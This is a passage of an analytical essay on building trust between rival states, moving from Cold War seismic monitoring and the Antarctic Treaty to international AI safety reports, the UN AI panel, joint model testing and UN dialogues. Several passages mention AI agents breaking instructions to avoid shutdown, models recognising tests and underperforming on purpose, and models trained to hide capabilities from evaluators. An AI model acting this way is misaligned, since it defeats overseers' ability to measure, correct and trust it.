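- From April to June 1991, 60 stations in 34 countries sent both levels of data, as the group reported to the Conference on Disarmament. Centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed them.
- From January 1995 a single centre in Arlington ran a prototype of the final system. More than 50 states took part, and the plan was for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. The trial continued until February 2000.

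The number of states involved was a safeguard against tampering. In 1958 the Western delegates objected that a technician could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires at a seismic station. A state can still do this at its own stations, but many other countries now record the same event, so it would have to alter their recordings too.

Negotiations on a complete ban began in January 1994, after the Cold War. The negotiators' mandate required them to take the group's work into account, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. They finished the treaty in 1996. Its monitoring system has 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary ones, which send data on request. Stations that detect sound waves in the air and sea or sample radioactive particles bring the planned total to 321, and the plan also includes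 16 laboratories (CTBTO (2023)). The primary network can detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America.

The group's members have an interest in calling it a success, but NORSAR (1996), the Norwegian seismic institute, pointed out during the negotiations that seismic monitoring was the best developed of the four methods, largely thanks to the group. The treaty also included the other three methods, which had not had twenty years of similar preparation, though their designers borrowed from the seismic network. The group's preparation therefore probably saved the negotiators time and gave them more confidence in the system, but they might have reached an agreement without it.

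NTI's profile *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* lists 187 states that have signed the test-ban treaty and 178 that have ratified it. The treaty is still not in force because some states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its monitoring stations operate anyway, so governments have accepted shared measurements more readily than the legal commitment those measurements were supposed to support.

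### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers around the main Soviet nuclear test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. American scientists set up the first station that July, and two more followed. The agreement gave the Academy the same right near the American test site in Nevada. The Soviet government had for decades called foreign monitoring on its territory a cover for spying, but now it let private American citizens bring instruments close to one of its most secret places.

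The Soviet Union conceded less than it seemed to. It had stopped testing in August 1985, so at first the stations had no nuclear tests to record, and they brought Moscow good publicity while it was urging the United States to stop testing too. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the authorities had the stations switched off during the explosions. A hostile government might also have agreed to such terms. The project did show that foreign monitoring stations were practicable in the Soviet Union, and it provided data on how well seismic waves travelled through the local rock. In August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the Soviet Union proposed that members of the Group of Scientific Experts routinely exchange full recordings.

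The official experiment of 1988 dealt with the quantity actually in dispute, the yield of Soviet tests. A treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration had accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. Much depended on how to convert magnitude into yield. Richards and Zavales give formulas from later research:

Nevada: *M* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

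Semipalatinsk: *M* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would put its yield at about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. American analysts allowed for some of the difference between the two sites but disagreed about how much to allow. The rock under the Soviet test site could therefore have made a legal test look like a violation.

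In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. They placed a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the scientists calculated the yield from the wave's speed. The private project could not have made this measurement, because only governments could let foreigners put instruments beside a live nuclear weapon. Seismometers recorded the same explosions, so both sides could compare the directly measured yield with the strength of the seismic signal. In 1990 the governments agreed on detailed rules for verifying the 1974 treaty, which then came into force.

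### Antarctica

During the International Geophysical Year, from July 1957 to December 1958, scientists from more than 60 countries studied the Earth and its atmosphere together. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, ran research stations in Antarctica. Seven of the twelve claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces had fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The participants agreed that research during the year would not affect anyone's claim.

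The twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and forbids military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. It suspends the dispute over territory without settling it, since no activity under the treaty can strengthen or weaken a claim. The original members may send observers at any time to any station and to ships and aircraft loading or unloading in Antarctica, and may inspect from the air. They need no permission for a particular visit and no evidence of suspicious activity. American observers visited Soviet stations in 1964.

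Advocates of science diplomacy often credit scientists with creating the trust that made the Antarctic Treaty possible. The scientists certainly affected which states negotiated it. The United States had earlier considered a settlement without the Soviet Union, but this became unrealistic once Soviet scientists were living in Antarctica. The International Geophysical Year also gave all twelve governments something useful to preserve and showed that their stations could work side by side.

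The timing suggests that low stakes mattered more than trust. Soviet diplomats accepted unrestricted inspection in Antarctica in the same weeks that Soviet and American seismologists were arguing in Geneva over when inspectors could enter the Soviet Union. The level of trust between the two governments was the same in both cases, but in Antarctica neither had missiles, cities or weapons factories to hide, and neither yet had a military use for the continent that it was reluctant to give up. Scientific cooperation also did not stop the missile race that followed Sputnik, which the Soviet Union launched as part of the International Geophysical Year.

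Low stakes only partly explain the Antarctic Treaty's success, because the territorial claims mattered a good deal to Argentina, Chile and Britain. These governments could accept the treaty because it let them keep their claims. Scientists had already tried the same arrangement for eighteen months, which is probably the most direct way their cooperation helped the diplomats.

### Conditions for joint measurement

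| Case | What the parties could measure or see | Instruments | Political permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 1958–59 | Strength of seismic signals | No agreed seismograph; the data on underground nuclear tests were American | For talks, but not for joint measurements |
| Group of Scientific Experts | Arrival and strength of seismic waves | National stations, reporting in a common format | A standing mandate from the disarmament conference |
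| Kazakhstan, 1986 | Seismic waves near the test site | American seismometers on Soviet soil | From Moscow, except during tests |
| Joint experiment, 1988 | Yield in kilotons | Each side's own, beside the other's bomb | From both governments |
| Antarctica | Troops, weapons and bases | Observers' own eyes | A permanent treaty right |

The failure of 1959 shows that having a measurable quantity is not enough. Both delegations in Geneva were discussing magnitudes and kilotons, but they had not collected the data together, so each could blame an unwelcome result on the other's instruments or methods. This was much harder in 1988, because each side had used its own equipment to measure the other's explosion.

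Political willingness was usually the last condition to be met. Seismologists could monitor underground tests fairly well by the late 1960s, but governments did not agree to a complete test ban until 1996. In the meantime, joint technical work could reduce how much trust an agreement would need, but it could not make a government want one.

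## Shared scientific reports and joint testing of AI

Cold War seismologists could state their disagreements in kilotons, but there is no comparable unit for how dangerous an AI model is, so governments have started with more basic steps. They have asked scientists from many countries to write a shared report on what researchers already know, and a smaller group of governments has had its own laboratories test the same models together.

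### What a common account can do for trust

A shared report may show state A how state B's experts see the danger, though it cannot show whether B is honest. The experts' view matters because a government that fears the results of a race has a selfish reason to hold back. For example, A might expect B to hold back with a probability of 0.9 if B's leaders accept that racing is dangerous, and to race if they do not. If A thinks there is an even chance that they accept it, A's estimate that B will hold back is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If B's scientists then help write a report that describes the danger plainly, and A raises the chance of acceptance to 0.8, the estimate becomes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This is above the threshold of 2/3 in the earlier example, even though A's opinion of B's motives has not improved.

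A shared report is weaker evidence to state A of what state B's leaders think than of what B's scientists think, because the leaders may never read it. How much A can infer about the leaders' views depends on who chose the authors and whether B's government had to accept the text.

Scientists also find it easier to agree when no immediate decision depends on their findings. Agreement was harder for the Geneva seismologists in 1959 because their findings would help decide how many inspections a treaty needed. United Nations University (2025) argues that bodies which assess evidence keep their credibility better if they do not also regulate. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, draws a more hopeful lesson from the period. According to UN News' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026), he responded to doubts about consensus on the UN's new AI panel by pointing out that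 scientists worked together even during the Cold War. However, a treaty came only twenty years after the seismologists' group first met.

### Two reports with overlapping authors

The International AI Safety Report is the older of the two main reports. Leaders at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for it, and the British government commissioned it, according to the research institute IISD. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise the writers. Australia, for example, nominated a research director from its national science agency. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the text.

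The 2026 edition lists China among its nominating countries but not the United States, which supported the first edition and declined to support the second. Researchers at American universities still helped write the 2026 edition, so a Chinese official can learn from it what some American scientists think, but very little about what the American government accepts.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and more formal. The General Assembly created it in August 2025. An open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of the applicants, with no more than two of any nationality, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The members serve in a personal capacity. In March they elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace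 Prize winner, as co-chairs. UN staff support the Panel but do not review or approve its findings.

Governments still disputed who should influence the Panel. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and guiding the Panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that when the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated.

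Agreement between the two reports does not amount to two independent confirmations. Bengio leads the first and co-chairs the Panel that produces the second. Two other Panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the Panel cites that report for several of its own claims. The senior advisers also included Bengio's three co-founders of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The overlap gives the reports a common language, but a government that distrusts this circle of scientists will discount all of its statements.

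### What governments gain and lose by approving the text

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives governments a much larger role. They help define its questions, and they review its drafts. Scientists judge the evidence and write the reports, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel on AI | IPCC |
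|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in the text | Nominees give technical feedback | None after appointing the members | Review of drafts; line-by-line approval of the summary |
| Final say | The writing team | The 40 members | Scientists for the full report; governments for the summary |
| Pace | About a year between editions | Annual, with shorter briefs in between | Six to seven years per cycle |

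A draft summary might say that AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human help, have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. A state whose companies sell agents might refuse to approve the sentence unless it also says "in laboratory settings". If some version of the sentence stays in, every government in the room has accepted it, and none can easily dismiss it later as a foreign opinion. State A would then know something about State B's leaders as well as its scientists. Omissions from an approved summary are harder to interpret, because outsiders cannot tell whether a warning is missing because the evidence was weak or because one government objected.

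In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) call line-by-line approval the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. It is also slow, and Oweke writes that it has become harder as climate change has become more political. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double about ten times in a six-year cycle, and a summary would describe systems that nobody used any more.

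The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise before the UN Panel existed. An advisory council would aim for consensus on the report but could approve or reword it by a two-thirds majority, with notes of dissent. This would stop a single objector from blocking a finding. But if China or the United States lost the vote, the other could no longer treat the text as something its rival had accepted, and approval builds trust mainly through that acceptance.

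### What the UN Panel found

In its July 2026 preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. A model may also have memorised the answers to public tests. Some models can recognise a test and deliberately perform worse, whether or not a person has told them to. The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not.

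The report also shows that few actors build the most capable systems. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. So although a UN forum can discuss the evidence with everyone, only a handful of companies and two governments could do much to slow development.

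The Panel declined to draw confident conclusions on some subjects. It found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but that the extent of the danger from non-state groups is poorly understood. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found little evidence of how well they work.

The Panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. Its report includes conflicting findings, such as a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 per cent among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, and almost no effect in Danish data. But it does not say where the Panel's own members disagreed. It claims "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Two of the members are American (Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer) and two are Chinese (Haitao Song and Jian Wang), so a signed dissent from any of them would have been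 useful to the other side. An official in Beijing cannot tell from the report whether the American members accept a particular warning.

Tucker and colleagues complain that the Panel smoothed over its members' disagreements. Months earlier, at a February meeting in New York, diplomats and experts had recommended making disagreements explicit and explaining the assumptions behind them, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). One argument for the Panel's choice is that a Chinese or Russian scientist may find it safer to join a vague consensus than to sign a statement that people at home can trace to them. Anonymous notes of dissent would protect such scientists and still show where the Panel's members disagree.

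Tucker and colleagues also ask how readers can be sure of the Panel's independence. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain fund the Panel along with the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, but the report does not give the amounts or conditions. Members must disclose their interests, yet the report contains no individual declarations, and by Oweke's count four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. Still, all three donor governments are American allies, and a government that disliked a finding could use that as an excuse to reject it. Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel warns against relying on developers' own tests, then bases many of its claims about capability on figures from developers or people close to them.

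Because the Panel did not need government approval, it could respond quickly to events. In September 2026, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, it presented a report on loss of control to the General Assembly. The report defined loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. Bengio said the three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

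Such a report could calm a crisis. After an attack like the imagined one on a Shanghai hospital, officials in Beijing would already have a scientific account, with two Chinese scientists among its authors, of how this might happen without an order from Washington. But a government that had ordered the attack could use the same account as an excuse, since it makes an accident more plausible in general without showing what happened in a particular case.

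The General Assembly also barred the Panel from considering military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons. The Panel's shared reports therefore leave out the systems that rival armed forces fear most, and each government still depends on its own intelligence about them.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Scientific reports summarise other people's measurements, but several governments have also set up institutes that test AI models themselves. In November 2024, ten of these institutes and similar offices began working together as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

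Its first joint exercise, in 2024, was mainly a trial of testing methods. American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, on several languages and on whether it invented facts about a text it was given. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that the exercise used testing software from two members, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The testers found that small differences in procedure could change the results.

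Two more exercises followed in 2025. One tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. The UN Panel reports the same pattern for languages with little machine-readable text. The other exercise examined AI agents, including the risk that they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud and cyberattacks.

Anyone can download Llama 3.1, so its testers did not need special access from a company or from each other. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024, but their governments are close allies. The network has so far built common methods among governments that mostly trust each other already. Washington and Beijing could also start with publicly available models, such as Llama and China's Qwen.

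### Why two laboratories get different scores

Part of the difference between two laboratories' scores is chance. Suppose a model can answer 70 per cent of a very large pool of questions, and two laboratories each draw 100 questions from it at random. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is about 6.5 points, so one laboratory could easily report 65 per cent and the other 75 without either having made a mistake. With 10,000 questions each, the standard error of the gap falls to about 0.65 points.

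Laboratories that use different methods may get different results, even if they add more test questions. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. A laboratory that adds this instruction may find a dangerous ability that another misses. The laboratories may also run slightly different versions of the model, because a host can compress it to make it cheaper to run. Graders may also disagree about the answers. If a model gives a vague reply in Swahili to a request for help with fraud, one grader may count it as a refusal and another as assistance.

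Testing agents involves further choices, such as which tools they may use and how long they may work. The UN Panel therefore wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system, with its tools, environment and users, instead of the model alone. This would make the results more realistic but harder to reproduce, since other evaluators would also have to match the environment.

To make their results comparable, rival laboratories would have to use the same model version and settings, prompts in each language, tools, number of attempts and grading rules. They would also need to agree beforehand on how to revise the method when new data come in, which the Geneva experts failed to do in 1958. Participants at the New York meeting said governments lack even shared definitions of harm and safety thresholds. Without these, two laboratories could agree on a score of 75 per cent and still disagree about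 whether the model is safe.

The need to keep test questions secret makes agreement harder. Developers may train models on published questions, deliberately or by accident, but a laboratory cannot check whether its rival's secret questions are fair. Each side could write half of the questions, much as the United States and the Soviet Union each brought their own instruments to the other's nuclear test site in 1988. Bucknall and colleagues also point to early trials of secure computing environments that keep test data private.

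The comparison with seismology is imperfect because an AI model, unlike a nuclear explosion, can behave differently when it is being measured. A government could submit a model that its developer had trained to hide its capabilities, and both laboratories might then agree on a false result. Common methods remove honest disagreement, but they do not yet give inspectors a way to detect deliberate deception.

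### Which safety research rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of technical work a state could do with a rival without harming itself. They considered four risks. The work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than the state itself. It might expose unrelated secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid. Or the rival might use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

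| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

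Verification suits joint work between rival states because it can confirm a claim without revealing much else. An inspector might check whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset, for example, and not need to know what else the developer used. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states similarly flew over each other's territory with certified sensors whose fixed resolution limited what they could see. The main dangers are that an inspector in a data centre will learn how its security works, or that a rival will build a way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

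Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They score best because they mostly record what both sides already know, although states have sometimes used standard-setting to favour their own industries. Infrastructure means shared software or computers, which a partner could use for other purposes. Evaluations can require expert knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, and joint testing may give a rival access to the model.

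The paper's ratings are its authors' judgements, not calculations from data, and they do not account for the benefits of cooperation. Some of the authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which has an interest in such cooperation. The paper does not rule out joint work in the two riskier areas.

Sharing safety knowledge can also pass on capability, although advocates of cooperation often claim otherwise. States can plausibly share a method of measuring how much computing power a training run used without this effect, since the measurement does nothing to improve the model. But reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models more useful as well as safer, and some testing methods also pass on capability. Suppose the leading state's model scores 80 on a task using a prompting technique that adds ten points, while its rival's model scores 60 without it. If the leader's testers explain the technique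 at a joint session, the rival's score rises to 70 and the lead halves.

Access to a model can have the same effect. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* lists Chinese companies' use of distillation among the most contentious AI issues between the two countries. A joint test that generated many thousands of answers from an unreleased American model could provide training data for distillation.

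Much safety knowledge is already public. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. Explaining a published method to a rival's scientists reveals only the practical details that the article left out. States have more to lose from sharing unpublished methods, especially those for testing whether a model can help attack a power grid or modify a pathogen.

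Bucknall and colleagues cite a precedent from nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a weapon without authorization. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the bombs worked, and a more secure Soviet arsenal made Americans safer too. But such locks can also add to military capability, because a government that trusts them can risk stationing more weapons near a front line. Better control over AI agents could likewise lead an army to use them where it would previously have considered them too risky.

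Cooperation on the least risky subjects may build the least trust. A state gives up almost nothing by helping to write a protocol based on common knowledge, so an untrustworthy state would help as readily as a trustworthy one. Joint research on verification is more promising, because a working method would reduce how much each side needs to trust the other.

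## United Nations forums open to every state

Most states take no part in joint tests of AI models or in the private talks between Chinese and Western scientists, yet an AI-assisted cyberattack could hit their hospitals. Some of their diplomats complain that richer countries write the rules. A forum open to every member of the United Nations lets these states question the leading AI states in public. If the forum later produces rules, no government can reject them by claiming it had no chance to speak.

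Public answers are also harder to tailor to each listener. In private, an American official could tell Japan that the United States will warn other countries about dangerous models, and tell Brazil that it will warn only its allies. In front of every delegation, the official has to give one answer, which any of them can quote later. That answer is still weak evidence of what the United States would do, because it is only a statement.

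Universal membership makes meetings longer. If 163 delegations each spoke for three minutes, their statements would take more than eight hours. It also makes texts less precise when the members have to agree on them. Suppose each state has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a given sentence, independently of the others. The chance that every state accepts the sentence is 98 per cent with two states, 82 per cent with 20 and 28 per cent with 128. Real objections are not independent, because allies object together and delegations trade concessions. But a larger membership still makes an objection more likely, and drafters can often get past one only by making the sentence vaguer.

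### How the Global Dialogue began

The Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on digital policy, committed UN members to holding a dialogue on AI. The General Assembly created the Dialogue on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus, according to the United Nations. Governments had already negotiated the text, including the disputed arrangements for the Scientific Panel. The list of subjects for the Dialogue looks like a compromise, with capacity-building for developing countries, human rights for the European Union, and open-source models for China, whose companies let anyone download many of their models.

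The organisers later grouped the resolution's seven subjects under four themes. They stressed that they were not reopening what governments had agreed, which suggests the list had been hard to settle.

| Thematic group | Subjects from the resolution |
|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity-building; open-source software, open data and open models |
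| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe systems; compatibility between different countries' rules |
| Human rights | Protection of rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

The United States let the resolution pass by consensus, perhaps because a forum that cannot bind anyone was not worth blocking. But it was the only country to push back when the UN launched the Dialogue, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported.

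The president of the General Assembly chose two ambassadors as co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Neither country has a leading AI developer, so they had no obvious commercial stake in the outcome, although Estonia is an American ally. Over eight months the organisers held regional and thematic consultations and received 1,532 written submissions from governments, companies, universities and other groups.

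Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Capacity-building means helping countries obtain computing power, data and trained staff. Developing countries make up about two thirds of the UN's members, so their priorities would tend to dominate any count of governments. The people who wrote in for other groups did so by choice and may care more about safety than most of their colleagues.

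The two priorities conflict less than the ranking suggests. A country without its own testers has to take a foreign company's word that a model is safe. It may also suspect that strict safety rules would keep it permanently behind. Training some of its engineers to test models would help with both problems and let it check what the leading states tell it. Money is the harder issue, because a dollar spent on data centres in poorer countries cannot go to safety research.

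### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations counted more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state or government and over 60 ministers. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an assessment on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, gives higher figures of more than 4,200 people and nearly 170 states.

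The United States attended despite its objections, but sent no minister. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House's science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Attending a non-binding forum doesn't commit a government to anything, so other states could conclude very little from the United States' presence.

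Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reported that China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and asked for a focus on capacity-building. He also said that countries had a right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. He did not name the United States in the reported remarks, but the principle would help Chinese companies sell to countries that Washington wants as partners.

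In the European Union's statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Roberto Viola asked for an independent scientific baseline, warned against a "race to the bottom" and tied AI governance to international human rights law. He also said that recent developments in frontier AI had shown the need for timely information-sharing and preparation across borders. This point addresses distrust between rivals more directly than most of what the other large powers said.

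The joint statement by China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, as EJIL: Talk! points out, and neither did Japan's statement. Australia and Uruguay did refer to human rights law, so the disagreement does not simply divide rich countries from poor ones. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, which means the bloc's statement did not reflect a difference among its members.

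These speeches repeated familiar positions, so delegates who had followed the subject would have learned little from them about American or Chinese intentions. The two governments had not moved closer in public by 23 September, when they spoke at the UN Security Council. CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), a Russian article that draws on Politico, reports that Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI. It also reports that the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global system as soon as possible and accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority. Yet that same month the two governments held an official round of talks on AI. A state's speeches at the UN are partly for third countries, and they can be a poor guide to what it will discuss with its rival in private.

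### The co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar wrote their own summary of the meeting, in which they found four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise, if states weigh its benefits against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of a system.
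- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four deals with losing control of AI systems or with the rivalry between the leading states, although most groups outside government had made safety their first choice. The last point is hard to reconcile with Washington's view that states should govern AI themselves. No government had to approve the wording, so a Chinese official cannot assume that the United States has accepted it.

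The meeting also produced practical initiatives, including a pledge on child safety and a network for exchanging help with capacity-building, both announced by UN Secretary-General António Guterres. The organisers counted more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives on the UN's online hub for partnerships, but this total does not separate commitments from announcements.

### A dialogue or a series of speeches?

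Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns write in the EJIL: Talk! assessment that dialogues "are not concurrent monologues" and that a useful discussion at the UN normally needs at least a minimum shared understanding of the problem. They found no such understanding on human rights, where the statements diverged, or on basic principles of governance. The statements also contained very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace. The three writers are more hopeful about universal access to AI, a theme that recurred in the statements, fits the UN's work on development, and could lead to actual commitments.

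The United Nations explains the modest results by saying that it never designed the Dialogue as a negotiating forum. The organisers expect shared understanding to build over several sessions. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected a treaty after two days, but a weaker one to the complaint about monologues, because states can answer each other's questions without negotiating. López had also raised expectations before the meeting by speaking of tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

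The format gave delegates few chances to question each other. Speakers signed up in advance, up to two thematic discussions ran at once, and the programme fitted 12 sessions into two days. A smaller country could put a pointed question to the United States or China in its own speech, but neither had to answer. The main advantage of universal membership for trust, that any state can question the major powers directly, was therefore mostly theoretical.

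The specialists whom Tanner and colleagues brought together in private later that month disagreed about the outcome. Several thought it was good on balance, and more than one saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for poorer countries to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) accepts that the UN process cannot constrain the United States or China, and sees its best use in making other countries' rules compatible. In Geneva, Costa Rica proposed that willing states reach "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027 by agreeing on terminology, risk categories, documentation, incident reports and methods for testing models in several languages. For example, similar AI agents at banks in Costa Rica and Kenya might delete customer records for the same reason. If one country files this as a software fault and the other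 as a loss of control, neither may notice the shared cause. A common reporting form would help them notice it, and they could adopt one without trusting each other's intentions.

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The UN calls the Dialogue a recurring annual event, but participants in the private discussion noted that its current mandate covers only one more meeting. A new Secretary-General could not abolish the Dialogue alone, since the General Assembly created it, but Chatham House warns that it could become a lower priority for the UN. Regular sessions matter for trust because delegates can compare what a government said last year with what it has done since, which two sessions allow only once.

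### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for much longer, and they do negotiate a text there. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties, and other states can attend as observers.

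| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Three informal meetings of experts |
| 2016 | The parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts |
| December 2021 | A review conference ended without a step towards binding rules |
| November 2023 | The parties told the group to draft "elements of an instrument" |
| September 2026 | The group agreed on the elements |
| November 2026 | A review conference gave the group two more years |

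The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if none of them objects. In 2021 the United States, Japan and other countries used this rule to block any progress towards binding measures, as The Japan Times (2021) reported. Two years later the parties agreed to ask the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. The phrase left open whether the result would be a treaty, a political declaration or something else, so governments that wanted a treaty and those that opposed one could work on the same draft.

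The group met for ten days in each of the next three years under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. From 2024 he circulated a "rolling text", which he revised as discussions went on. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This rule makes it safer to compromise early, because a delegation that accepts a broad definition in the first paragraph can withdraw its consent if a later paragraph turns that definition into a ban on one of its weapons. But the rule also allows a delegation to reopen years of work in the final week.

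That seems to have happened in 2026. The group adopted its report on 4 September, and In den Bosch presented it to the parties the following week. In a machine-made transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria's delegate said that a few delegations, which he did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the head of the campaign Stop Killer Robots blamed the United States, Russia and their allies.

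According to In den Bosch, the surviving text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirms that the laws of war apply to it. It requires human judgement and control to ensure that an attack is lawful, and specifies how people should exercise them. It also covers responsibility and measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life. The description of the weapons may be the most useful part for building trust, because a shared definition can prevent false accusations of cheating.

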